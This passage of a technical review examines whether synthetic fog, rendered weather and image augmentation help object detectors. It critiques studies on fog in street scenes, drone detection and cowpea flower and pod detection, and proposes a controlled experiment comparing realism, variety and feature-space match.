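The table gives the average mAP of Faster R-CNN for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The first three test columns use other scenes from the same American dataset, either clear or with synthetic fog. The last column uses 1,140 real foggy images from Bijelic and colleagues' drives in Europe.

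| Training images | Clear | Synthetic fog, 150 m | Synthetic fog, 50–300 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.3350 | 0.2636 | 0.2489 | 0.0653 |
| Fog, 150 m | 0.2927 | 0.3191 | 0.3046 | 0.0630 |
| Fog, 50–300 m | 0.3079 | 0.3193 | 0.3119 | 0.0590 |

In synthetic fog at 150 metres, training on foggy images added 5.6 points. A detector trained on only 27,000 of the foggy images scored 0.2580, almost as high as one trained on all 270,000 clear images. In real fog, however, the detector trained on clear images did best. Its lead was small but probably not due to chance, since scores varied by only about 0.001 between seeds. A detector trained on Multifog KITTI, an older set of 7,481 images with synthetic fog, also showed no gain in real fog, scoring 0.0597 compared with 0.0603 for one trained on clear KITTI images.

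This is good evidence that a gain in synthetic fog can fail to carry over to real images, but weaker evidence that synthetic fog is useless. All three detectors in the table did very badly on the real images, which came from a different camera on a different continent. Much of the drop from 0.335 to 0.065 may therefore have nothing to do with fog, and a detector that fails for other reasons may not benefit from fog training. Mohamed and Huang don't report scores on clear images from the European drives, which would show how much of the drop was due to the change of camera and country.

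The foggy training images also replaced the clear ones instead of adding to them. Nearby cars look almost clear even in fog, and the detectors trained on fog scored 2.7 to 4.2 points lower in clear scenes. Speech engineers avoid this kind of loss by keeping clean recordings in the training set. Mohamed and Huang did not test a mixture of clear and foggy images.

### Whether varied fog saves a quarter of the data

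Mohamed and Huang conclude that varying the visibility reduces the number of synthetic images needed by 25%. In the varied synthetic fog, Faster R-CNN scored 0.3027 after training on three quarters of the varied set and 0.3046 after training on the whole fixed set. YOLOX-S, a smaller detector, scored 0.2517 and 0.2515 respectively. They found no statistically significant difference in three of four such comparisons. In the fourth, with Faster R-CNN in fog at 150 metres, the smaller varied set did slightly worse.

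With only three runs of each detector, the test could easily miss a modest difference, so it does not show that the two sets are equally good. Comparing sets of the same size is more informative. At three quarters of the full size, varying the visibility raised the score by 0.4 to 0.5 points in three comparisons and lowered it by 0.3 in the fourth. On clear images from the same American dataset, it raised the score by 1.5 points for Faster R-CNN and 0.5 for YOLOX-S. In real fog, however, the detector trained on varied visibility had the lowest score of the three.

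### Fine-tuning on real fog

Mohamed and Huang next took the detectors trained on synthetic fog and fine-tuned them on real fog. They split the 1,140 real images by scene, with about 70% (roughly 800 images) for training and 15% (roughly 170) for testing.

The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. If w stands for the weights, g for the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η for the learning rate, a simple update is

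w_new = w − η · g

The table gives mAP on the real test images at the default rate, η = 0.02, and at η = 0.2.

| Synthetic pre-training | Default rate | Ten times the default |
|---|---|---|
| None, real fog only | 0.2553 | Not reported |
| American streets, fog at 150 m | 0.2450 | 0.2567 |
| American streets, fog at 50–300 m | 0.2487 | 0.2610 |
| Multifog KITTI | 0.2357 | 0.2670 |

At the default learning rate, synthetic pre-training made the detector worse than training on real fog alone, an effect called negative transfer. Mohamed and Huang suggest that the small updates left the weights too close to their values from pre-training on synthetic fog. Lower rates made the detector worse still, by up to 40% relative to training on real fog alone. Ten times the default rate worked best, twenty times was worse, and training broke down at fifty times or more.

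The abstract reports a gain of up to 0.0117 over training on real fog alone. That gain came from Multifog KITTI, while the new fog's best gain was 0.0057.

Neither gain is secure, because Mohamed and Huang tried several learning rates for the pre-trained detectors but only the default for the detector trained on real fog alone. Raising the rate improved the pre-trained detectors by 0.012 to 0.031. If a higher rate improved the real-only detector by 0.006, the new fog's lead would disappear. They also compared the rates on the test images, which favours whichever rate happens to suit those images.

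*Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, measuring negative transfer against an optimally tuned model without pre-training. By that standard, nobody knows whether the higher learning rate removed the negative transfer in fog or only seemed to because the baseline was weak.

### When pre-training helps and when it hurts

*Features are fate* (2024) analyses the same problem in a simplified network that computes only weighted sums. Suppose w now stands for the weights that solve the new task and s for those learned in pre-training. A small set of real examples determines the weights in only some directions, and fine-tuning leaves the rest at their starting values. In those remaining directions, starting from zero gives an average error proportional to |w|², while starting from s gives one proportional to |w − s|². If w and s have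 equal length and θ is the angle between them,

|w − s|² = 2|w|² (1 − cos θ)

This is smaller than |w|² only when cos θ is greater than 1/2, so θ must be below 60 degrees. Pre-training on a less similar task makes the result worse. If there are enough real examples to determine every weight, the starting point doesn't affect the result.

A real detector is far more complicated, so the 60-degree limit does not apply to it directly. But the calculation suggests why a small, similar dataset might be a better starting point than a huge, different one. Multifog KITTI has 7,481 images of European streets with visibilities of 20 to 80 metres. At the higher learning rate, it worked better than 270,000 foggy images of American streets, perhaps because its streets look more like those in the European test images.

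Another of Mohamed and Huang's experiments suggests the same thing. When they added their own varied fog to KITTI, the detector reached 0.2720 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.2610 for the same method on American streets. The comparison is rough because the KITTI experiment used denser fog and they do not state its learning rate.

A high learning rate can also erase useful earlier learning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), larger rates improved language models on the new task up to a point but made them worse on the original text. A detector fine-tuned on fog at ten times the default rate might similarly get worse in clear air, but Mohamed and Huang report no clear-weather scores after fine-tuning.

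### Fog that looks real to people

Mohamed and Huang also asked 22 non-experts to compare their fog with Multifog KITTI. Each person saw 20 clear street images, each with two foggy versions set to the same visibility, and chose the more realistic version. They preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog in 92.95% of the 440 judgements, though these covered only 20 scenes.

People's preference for the new fog did not translate into better detection. After fine-tuning on real fog, the detector trained on the older fog scored 0.2787, and those trained on the new fog scored 0.2587 and 0.2720. Scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, so these figures do not establish which fog is better for training. Mohamed and Huang gave both kinds of fog the same estimated distances in the detection test, to isolate the effect of fog colour and brightness. People had judged the older fog with its original distances,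 which may have caused some of its obvious faults, so the two results do not compare exactly the same images.

### Training order and the share of real images

Engineers can train on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards, as Mohamed and Huang did, or mix them from the start. In *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025), training on synthetic data first did better than mixing in 69 of 89 comparisons. Mixing could do better when the synthetic data looked very different from the real images, as hand-drawn sketches did. The study did not test object detection.

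*Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) compares the two orders for a YOLO detector, using four kinds of synthetic image and three amounts of real data. Training on synthetic images first won in 10 of 12 cases. Its lead, averaged over the four kinds, was 9.7 points with 2.5% of the available real images, but only 2.5 points with 10%. A likely reason is that a few real images in a mixture have little influence on the weights, like a few foggy frames in a mostly clear dataset. A final stage of training on real images alone gives them more influence.

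The share of synthetic images matters too. *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) gives results for a detector of pressure gauges:

| Real images | Synthetic images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.936 |
| 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.868 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.962 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 0.928 |

Replacing half the real images with synthetic ones lowered the detector's score by 6.8 points, while keeping all the real images and adding an equal number of synthetic ones raised it by 2.6. Adding three times as many synthetic images as real ones made the detector slightly worse than training on real images alone, although the accompanying text says it was better. The best proportion of synthetic images will differ between tasks, but these figures are a reason to test more than one.

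Even a few real images can make a large difference. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of pallet detection, training on up to 500 synthetic images alone was not good enough for the real task. Combining synthetic images with 10% of the real ones gave the most notable improvement.

None of these experiments tested weather conditions. If the coverage gap were fog, the final stage would probably have to include real images taken in clear weather as well as foggy ones, because a detector fine-tuned only on fog might lose accuracy in clear weather.

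### Rendered weather and drones in mostly clear air

Lenhard and colleagues obtained much larger gains with their rendered drone images, though not in bad weather. They first tested seven YOLO detectors trained without weather images. In pairs of rendered scenes that differed only in the weather, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false alarms barely changed.

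They then retrained the detectors with weather images added. The original training data had about 140,000 synthetic images and 7,800 real ones, and the new images increased the total by 37%. On LRDDv1, a real dataset of distant drones, mAP50 rose by an average of 12.7 points, from 0.44 to 0.57. Each of the seven detectors gained at least 10 points.

Yet the detectors still missed 46.9% of the drones in LRDDv1, compared with 47.3% before. mAP can improve while the miss rate barely changes because it also depends on how well the boxes fit and how confidence scores rank correct boxes above wrong ones. A box around a tiny drone can fail the overlap test because it is a few pixels off. These improvements would help a system that tracks drones precisely, but would do little for one that has to raise an alarm whenever a drone appears.

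On DUT Anti-UAV, the source of the real training images, the share of missed drones fell from 9.8% to 5.4%. False alarms rose from 2.6% to 4.6% of all reported drones, so part of the improvement may come from the detectors reporting drones more readily. On a third dataset, LRDDv2, four detectors improved and three got worse, and all still missed more than 60% of the drones.

These real test sets show drones in summer and winter, mainly under clear or overcast skies. Some scenes in LRDDv2 count as rainy, but they mostly show grey skies rather than visible rain. Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge that they lack real images for testing the detectors in bad weather. The 12.7-point gain therefore does not show that rendered snow helps a detector find drones in real snow.

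### More weather or simply more images

The gain could also come from the larger training set. To check this, Lenhard and colleagues kept the total constant by replacing ordinary synthetic images with weather images. They repeated this with five random selections. The table gives mAP50 on real images, including their own recordings from two fixed cameras.

| Test images | No weather images | Weather replaces other synthetic images | Weather added |
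|---|---|---|---|
| LRDDv1 | 0.578 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| LRDDv2 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.530 |
| DUT Anti-UAV | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.967 |
| Camera 1, summer | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| Camera 1, winter | 0.827 | 0.842 | 0.836 |
| Camera 2, summer | 0.909 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Camera 2, winter | 0.749 | 0.736 | 0.675 |

On the three public datasets, replacing ordinary images with weather images did not consistently help. It did help with the first camera in summer, where Lenhard and colleagues think the new images matched the scenery better.

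However, they ran this check on only one detector, YOLO-FEDER FusionNet, which they had designed to detect drones against cluttered backgrounds such as trees. FusionNet had gained nothing on LRDDv1 even when the weather images were added without removing any others, so the check does not show why the other seven detectors improved so much there. Those detectors may have benefited from the weather, the larger number of images, or the 37% more training updates that came with them. The drones in the new images are also smaller on average, which could help on a dataset of distant drones regardless of the weather. With the weather images, the seven detectors scored about as well as FusionNet had without them.

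Some missed drones resulted from low image resolution rather than a coverage gap, so more training images could hardly help. The detectors shrink each picture to 640 by 640 pixels, which removes most of the detail from a distant drone. Adding weather images raised FusionNet's score for the smallest drones in LRDDv2 only from 0.125 to 0.133. When the team instead cut each picture into overlapping tiles and processed them at full resolution, the score rose to 0.312, but the share of false alarms rose from 24% to 43% and detection took more than four times as long.

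### Bean plants in an unfamiliar field

*Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (Kamangir, Berlingeri and colleagues, 2026) tested a real change of conditions outside street scenes. It used a YOLO detector to find flowers and pods on cowpea plants, which a camera vehicle photographed in two Californian fields, Davis and Kearney, in 2022 and 2023. The table gives mAP50, multiplied by 100, for tests containing something missing from the training data. A range covers both directions, such as training in Davis and testing in Kearney, and the reverse.

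| New in the test | Flowers | Pods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.3 | 65.1 |
| Plant variety | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Year | 64.5–65.7 | 50.2–51.6 |
| Place | 51.7–67.3 | 48.2–51.3 |
| Variety and place | 50.6–60.8 | 45.0–53.8 |

A new plant variety lowered the score by less than 2 points, while a new place lowered it by 9 to 25. An engineer who checked coverage only by plant variety would therefore have missed the larger gap. Brightness, contrast and sharpness differed strongly between the two fields, which suggests that the surroundings and the image quality caused much of the loss. But one field may also be harder than the other, and a detector trained in one field probably saw fewer images than one trained in both.

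The team tried to repair the loss with 1,000 rendered images each for flowers and pods. A program altered their brightness, colour, noise and sharpness to imitate a real camera, and searched for the settings that made them most similar to real photographs, which did not need annotations. It measured similarity partly with the Wasserstein distance. For a single property such as brightness, in two equally large sets of images, this means sorting the values in each set and averaging the differences between values of the same rank.

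In the Kearney field, training only on rendered flowers gave a score of 2.6 with ordinary 8-bit images and no camera effects, and 22.8 with the best camera effects and images that kept the renderer's full range of brightness. A closer match to real photographs did not always raise the score. For the 8-bit images, the search cut the measured difference from real photographs by 26%, but the average score for flowers and pods without any real training images stayed at about 9.

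### What a few real images added

Kamangir and colleagues next added one, five or ten annotated photographs from the target field. They repeated each test with ten random selections of photographs, since one photograph may be much more useful than another. With one photograph from Kearney, the score for pods was 8.9 without rendered images and 35.4 with them. The score for flowers was about 30 either way, but it varied much less between selections with rendered images. With ten photographs, rendered images raised the score for flowers from 42.9 to about 56.

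The paper's claim that five real images were enough to match the "real-data baseline" needs qualification. For flowers in Kearney, the detector trained on rendered images and five photographs scored 51.8, and the baseline scored 51.7. But that baseline is the detector trained in Davis, which had already lost about 25 points by moving to the new field. The detector trained on data from both fields scored 76.3.

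Kamangir and colleagues do not report whether rendered images work better than adding five Kearney photographs to the Davis set. A farmer or plant breeder who already has annotated images from Davis would want that comparison. The result is still useful for someone with no annotated field images, who could get similar accuracy with far less annotation.

The repair worked less well for a new year. With ten photographs from 2022, the best score for flowers was 60.5, close to the 64.5 of a detector trained on real images from 2023. For pods, the best score was 35.2, well below that detector's 50.2.

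### Why the three studies disagree

The gains were largest where the detector had the least relevant real data or did badly for other reasons. One photograph was too little to learn what a pod looks like, so the detector needed the rendered pods. Adding fog to images of American streets introduced no new cars or pedestrians, and the fine-tuned detector already had about 800 real foggy images. The rendered drones helped the general-purpose detectors on LRDDv1 but not the specialised one, which started with a higher score.

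The studies also tested different changes in conditions. Only Mohamed and Huang tested whether the gain appears in real fog, and their test also changed the camera and country. Lenhard and colleagues mostly measured whether rendered weather helps in clear or overcast air, and Kamangir and colleagues measured adaptation to another field or year. A large gain with drones or pods is therefore no reason to expect a similar gain in foggy traffic.

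### What a fair test needs

A fair test of synthetic fog needs real foggy images and real clear ones, preferably from the same camera and roads. It also needs several training sets, so that engineers can separate the effect of fog from the effect of extra images:

| Training set | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Real clear images | Starting point |
| The same, plus synthetic clear images | Effect of more data |
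| The same, plus an equal number of synthetic foggy images | Effect of adding fog |
| The same, plus real foggy images | How much real examples can repair |

The synthetic clear and foggy images should show the same scenes, and the detectors trained with each set should receive the same number of training updates. The difference between their scores in real fog then measures what the synthetic fog itself contributed. Shapiro and colleagues came close to this design by including simple image effects and real bad-weather images as comparisons.

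Engineers also need to tune every detector equally thoroughly. If they try six learning rates for the detector with synthetic fog, they should try the same six for the others and choose the best for each using separate validation images. This is practical because fine-tuning on 800 images takes far less computing than pre-training on 270,000.

They should also repeat each run with several seeds. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes how small disturbances early in training can lead a network to a different solution, and finds a similar sensitivity in fine-tuning. In the drone experiments, the score for the second camera in winter varied by 0.074 across the five selections of replaced images, as much as the apparent loss from adding weather images. The additional scores have to come from actual training runs. Kamangir and colleagues ran part of their statistical analysis on scores drawn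 at random from the averages and spreads they had already measured, which adds no new evidence.

More seeds do not make up for a small test set, because every run uses the same test images. The fog test by Mohamed and Huang had about 170 images with roughly 500 labelled objects. Suppose two detectors disagree on 10% of those objects. The first finds 28 that the second misses, and the second finds 22 that the first misses. The first detector's recall is then 1.2 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about √50 / 500, or 1.4 points. For a 1.2-point gain to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 2,800 objects. The full set of 1,140 images contains 3,362 objects, so the team could have tested on enough objects by dividing the images into several parts and testing on each part in turn.

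Engineers need to weigh the gain in fog against any loss in clear air. In Mohamed and Huang's synthetic tests, training on varied fog instead of clear images gained 5.6 points in fog at 150 metres and lost 2.7 points in clear air. If fog made up 1% of driving, the detector would do worse most of the time. Its makers would then need to keep clear images in the training set or show that the improvement in fog prevents enough accidents to justify the loss.

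## Whether realism, variety or a match to the noise matters most

People strongly preferred Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog to an older kind, but it did not clearly produce better detectors. Looking real to people may therefore be the wrong goal, and researchers have proposed two others. The first is variety. If synthetic images differ enough from one another, the network should process real images as one more variation. The second is to match the real condition's effect inside the network. The network's layers turn an image into numbers called features, and the training images should disturb these features in the same way as the real condition does.

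An engineer whose training data covers fog poorly would do different work for each goal. Realism requires refining the colour and depth of the synthetic fog. Variety requires rendering streets with many kinds of light and texture. Matching the noise requires measuring how real fog changes the features and choosing an alteration that changes them the same way, even if it looks nothing like fog.

### Cars with random textures

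Domain randomisation deliberately gives up realism for variety. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to train a network that located simple shapes on a table for a robot arm. Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) applied it to car detection in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. Their program placed up to 14 cars at random positions in an empty three-dimensional scene and added other shapes, such as cones, spheres and trees. It covered both the cars and the shapes with random photographs, lit them with 1 to 12 lamps, chose a random camera angle and pasted the result over an unrelated photograph. Because the other shapes had equally strange surfaces, a detector could not find the cars by their odd colours alone.

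The team compared these images with Virtual KITTI, a rendered dataset built to recreate the streets of KITTI as closely as possible. They trained three detectors on each set and tested them on 500 real KITTI images. The table gives average precision for cars.

| Detector | Randomised scenes | Virtual KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 46.3 | 36.1 |
| R-FCN | 71.5 | 64.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 78.1 | 79.7 |

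Two detectors did better with the randomised scenes, but the strongest detector did slightly better with the realistic ones. The comparison also gave variety an advantage, because the team used 100,000 randomised images and only 2,500 from Virtual KITTI. They point out that the extra images take almost no effort to make, since their program produces 30 a second. That is a practical reason to use randomised scenes, but a set 40 times as large might give better results even if each realistic image were more useful.

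Fine-tuning on 6,000 real images reversed the order for Faster R-CNN. The model pre-trained on randomised scenes then reached 98.5, about 1.6 points more than the one pre-trained on Virtual KITTI and 2.1 more than the one trained on real images alone. But the team fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate they used for real images alone, so part of the 2.1-point gain may come from the lower learning rate.

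To find out which kinds of variety mattered, Tremblay and colleagues removed them one at a time from a training set that gave a score of 73.7. Using a single fixed light lowered the score to 67.6, leaving out the random textures on the cars lowered it to 69.0, and leaving out the extra shapes lowered it by only about a point. When the detectors had to find nearly every car, those trained on randomised scenes produced more false alarms, perhaps because the cars were placed at random and so never appeared in parked rows.

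KITTI shows only clear weather, so these results concern transfer from rendered to real images, not filling a coverage gap in fog or snow. They still suggest that rendered bad-weather images should vary in lighting too.

*SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) supports variety within physical limits. Researchers trained a current detector, YOLO11m, on rendered images of industrial objects and tested it on real ones. Random materials worked better than hand-chosen textures, and random coloured lighting also helped. But the random materials were physically based, meaning they reflected light as real surfaces do, so the images were both varied and partly realistic. More images of the same kind soon added little, with mAP50 rising only from 94.9 to 95.1 between the two largest random sets, of up to 3,200 images.

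### What a realism score predicts

*The Power of Light* (2026) argues for realistic indirect lighting, which is light that reaches an object after bouncing off other surfaces. It also describes earlier work in which the realism of the object mattered more than that of the whole image. If that holds for weather, engineers should spend more effort simulating how fog changes a pedestrian's outline than simulating the clouds.

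Researchers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network computes features for a set of real images and a set of synthetic ones, and the FID compares their averages and spreads. For a single feature it reduces to

FID = (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)²

where μ and σ are the average and spread of the feature over the real images, and μ′ and σ′ those over the synthetic images. A lower score means a closer resemblance.

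A better FID score does not always mean better training images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) gave some images from a diffusion model the textures of paintings while keeping the shapes of the objects. They trained classifiers on a mixture of real and synthetic images and tested them on simulated noise, blur and weather. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, restyling half the synthetic images worsened the FID from 3.3 to 13.1, but robustness to the distortions was highest at that proportion. On TinyImageNet, when they trained only on synthetic images, robustness was highest with every image restyled.

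Siedel and colleagues expected this because generated textures contain flaws. Random textures hide the flaws, so the network has to learn shapes instead. But they computed the FID against clean photographs and tested robustness on distorted ones. The result is therefore evidence against imitating clean images too closely, but it doesn't show whether imitating real fog more closely would help a network in real fog.

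### Many simple distortions at once

General-purpose augmentation adds variety without rendering or generating anything. It applies simple operations to each image during training, such as shifting, rotating or changing the colours. AugMix, a widely used method, applies several chains of operations to copies of an image and blends the results with the original. TrivialAugment picks one operation at random instead. Other methods combine images, such as mixup, which overlays them, and mosaic, which arranges parts of them in a grid.

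With some of these methods, the original labels may no longer fit the altered image. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes how mixup for detectors usually keeps the boxes from both images. If one image contributes only 30% of the mixture, its pedestrians keep their boxes even though they may be as faint as people in fog.

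Engineers can fill a known gap by simulating the missing condition at a chosen strength, such as fog with a visibility of 150 metres. General-purpose augmentation does not target a particular condition, so it may help in conditions that nobody anticipated. But it has no visibility setting, and shifting or recolouring a whole image cannot make distant cars fade more than near ones. Kamangir and colleagues took an approach between these two, tuning camera effects to their target field. They describe the augmentation built into standard detectors as independent of where the detector will work.

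The variety that simple augmentation adds is hard to beat on standard tests. Siedel and colleagues report that the classifiers ranked highest for robustness to distortions on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had relied only on rule-based augmentation. Hammam and colleagues achieved two thirds of the gain in real rain simply by flipping images. A test of synthetic fog should therefore include general-purpose augmentation for comparison.

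The training set should keep clean images alongside the distorted ones. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares many augmentation methods on simulated distortions, deliberate attacks and changes of image style. Every method that sometimes left an image nearly unchanged beat ordinary training in overall robustness.

### Whether one noise protects against another

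Variety helps with a condition missing from the training data only if a network can transfer what it learned from one disturbance to another. In speech recognition, training on several kinds of real noise worked better on a bus than training on bus noise alone. Results with image noise are less encouraging.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 classes. They used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. The two look much alike to people. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing (6.25% accuracy) on uniform noise, and one trained on uniform noise did about as badly on salt-and-pepper noise. Training on more varied images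 barely helped. Two other networks trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, scored 11 to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that one kind of noise could protect against many distortions. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned it with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. The random amounts in Gaussian noise follow a bell curve. The test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 simulated distortions at five strengths. The table gives the accuracy on all of them and on some examples.

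| Distortion | Ordinary training | With Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| The 12 that are not noise | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

Impulse noise closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, so the 33-point gain is the kind of transfer that Geirhos and colleagues did not find. Accuracy on clean images barely fell, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

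Both results can hold because the experiments differed. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and kept half the images clean, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained their single-noise networks from scratch on only noisy images. Geirhos and colleagues also used far stronger noise. Their strongest salt-and-pepper setting replaced 95% of the pixels, and they reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. A network trained on such images may learn a trick that works for only one type of noise, while milder noise leaves shapes that the network can still use.

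The strength of the noise also has to suit the network. Rusak and colleagues got the best overall result with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A mixture of five weaker levels worked better against noise but raised accuracy on the other 12 distortions only to 45.2%. Neither study tested the differences between the two experiments one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

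Noise training slightly lowered accuracy in fog, which is the exception that matters for bad-weather driving. Training on the wrong disturbance can lower accuracy far more. Rusak and colleagues tested a larger network that another team had trained against tiny, deliberately harmful changes to each image. It scored 4.6% in simulated fog, compared with 49.1% for a similar network trained normally.

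More variety helped when Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with images repainted in random styles. Accuracy in fog was 57% for the combination, compared with 44% for noise alone and 47% for repainted images alone.

Current networks may depend less on such training. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the warning that networks trained on particular distortions fail on unseen ones, but also notes that networks pretrained on large datasets are more robust from the start. Most of the evidence on noise comes from smaller networks, so it may overstate how far a current detector's robustness would be limited to the kinds of noise it was trained on.

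### Measuring the match inside the network

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer a way to predict which disturbances protect against each other. They pass an image through a trained network before and after an alteration t and take the difference in features. Averaging this over many images gives f(t), the typical effect of the alteration. The distance between an augmentation and a distortion, which they call a corruption, is then

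d = min over a of |f(a) − f̄(c)|

Here a runs over random samples of the augmentation, and f̄(c) is the average effect of the corruption. The measure uses only the smallest distance, so one close sample is enough to make it low.

Suppose a corruption shifts two features by (4, 0) on average. A narrow augmentation always shifts them by (3, 1), which is √2, or about 1.4, from the corruption's average. A broad augmentation shifts them in all directions, with an average of (0, 0), but one of its samples shifts them by (4, 0.5), which is only 0.5 from the corruption's average. The broad augmentation should therefore protect better, even though its own average is farther away.

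To test the distance measure, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers with all 512 subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two give exactly the same order. The pattern often made visual sense. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image, which looks like a blur, helped against motion blur, while changing colours did not.

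Training examples that closely match the noise can also work when they are rare. In another experiment, the team trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Detectors that have seen a few foggy frames still fail, but those frames show the same few streets in every pass through the dataset, whereas a program can alter different images each time. If it alters a random 1% in each of 100 passes, about 63% of the images will appear in altered form at least once.

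Mintun and colleagues then built a set of ten corruptions that were far from those in ImageNet-C by their measure of features, but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. The table shows how many percentage points several methods cut from the error rate on each set.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, a learned choice of simple operations | 3.1 | 2.0 |
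| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise from Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images through another network | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patches of noise lost most of their benefit on the dissimilar corruptions, whereas AugMix kept more than half. Variety may therefore help partly by producing a match, because a broad augmentation is more likely to produce something close to a condition nobody planned for. The results for the last two methods in the table come from published networks trained with different settings, so their gains are less exact than the rest.

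For bad weather, the evidence has two weaknesses. The measure did not predict how well AutoAugment worked in fog, and it correlated poorly with errors caused by changes in brightness. Mintun and colleagues also tested only simulated corruptions. They suggest looking for alterations close to real ones in feature space, but did not try this.

### Learning the marks of synthesis

A network can also do better on synthetic images by learning to recognize marks the generator leaves in them. Suppose engineers have too few images of cyclists in fog, so they add 1,000 generated ones, all containing a cyclist. If the generator leaves a faint grain in all its images, every training image with the grain contains a cyclist. A network that relies on the grain will do well on more images like these but miss cyclists in real fog, where there is no grain. Adding generated images of foggy streets without cyclists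 would make the grain an unreliable sign of a cyclist.

Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, address such shortcuts during training. The program that makes a synthetic image often has a record of which pixels belong to the object, and the team calls this record provenance. They use it as a mask M, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. They also compute the input gradient g, which measures how much the network's score for the correct class would change if each pixel changed slightly. The training loss is

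L = L_class + α · |(1 − M) · g|²

L_class is the usual loss for wrong answers, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the score is 2a + 3b, where a is a pixel on a bird and b is a pixel in the background, the gradients are 2 and 3. The mask removes the bird pixel's gradient, so the penalty is α · 3² = 9α. Training lowers this penalty by making the network rely less on the background.

The team tested this on photographs whose backgrounds an image model had edited. In Waterbirds, a test with two classes of bird, the background in the training images usually indicates the class. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent.

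| Training | Waterbirds | Wild animals | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 62.2 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| With edited photographs | 71.4 | 83.5 | 71.7 |
| With edited photographs and the penalty | 80.7 | 84.4 | 72.0 |

A separate experiment on locating birds shows that the choice of mask affects the result. The method scored 65.1% with correct masks, 62.3% without any penalty and 60.5% with random masks. For the edited photographs, moderately wrong masks lowered the score by less than one point.

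The large gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on backgrounds. It is weaker evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on artifacts left by a generator, because the misleading backgrounds were already in the original photographs. The much smaller gains on the other two datasets could come from reduced reliance on either backgrounds or generator artifacts.

The method would also need changes to work for weather. For edited images, Nagano and colleagues find the mask by comparing the picture before and after editing and treating whatever changed as background. They acknowledge that many of these masks are inaccurate. Fog changes the pedestrian as well as the street, so this comparison would mark the pedestrian as background too. Engineers could make the mask from the original labels instead, but the penalty would still ignore any marks the generator leaves on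 the pedestrian. The team did not test weather or noise.

### An experiment to separate the three answers

Fog would suit a direct comparison because *ACDC* pairs each foggy frame with a clear one from nearly the same spot. Researchers could use some of these pairs to measure how real fog shifts the features of a network trained only in clear weather, and keep foggy frames from other routes for the final test. The frames in a pair also differ in traffic and light, so they should also measure the shift between clear drives of the same route to see how much these differences contribute.

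They would then make many training sets by altering the same clear photographs with physical fog, learned generators and random distortions. For each set they would measure three properties:

- Realism: how often people mistake its images for real fog.
- Variety: how widely its images spread in feature space.
- Match: how close its nearest samples come to the shift caused by real fog.

From these sets they would choose eight that cover every combination of high and low values. Each detector would also train on the unaltered photographs, with the same number of updates and equally careful tuning. Five random seeds per set would make 40 training runs. Testing in real snow as well as real fog would show whether a gain depends on having imitated the right condition.

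| If this matters most | Best sets in real fog | Best sets in real snow |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Those that people mistake for fog | No clear winner |
| Variety | The most varied | The most varied |
| Match | Those closest to real fog in feature space | Those that happen to be close to snow |

The most informative comparison is between training on synthetic fog that looks real but doesn't shift the network's features as real fog does, and training on a strange-looking distortion that does. If the network trained on the distortion performs better in real fog, engineers can stop judging synthetic weather by eye. If nobody can make convincing fog that shifts the features wrongly, realism and matching lead to the same images, and engineers can use whichever is easier to measure.

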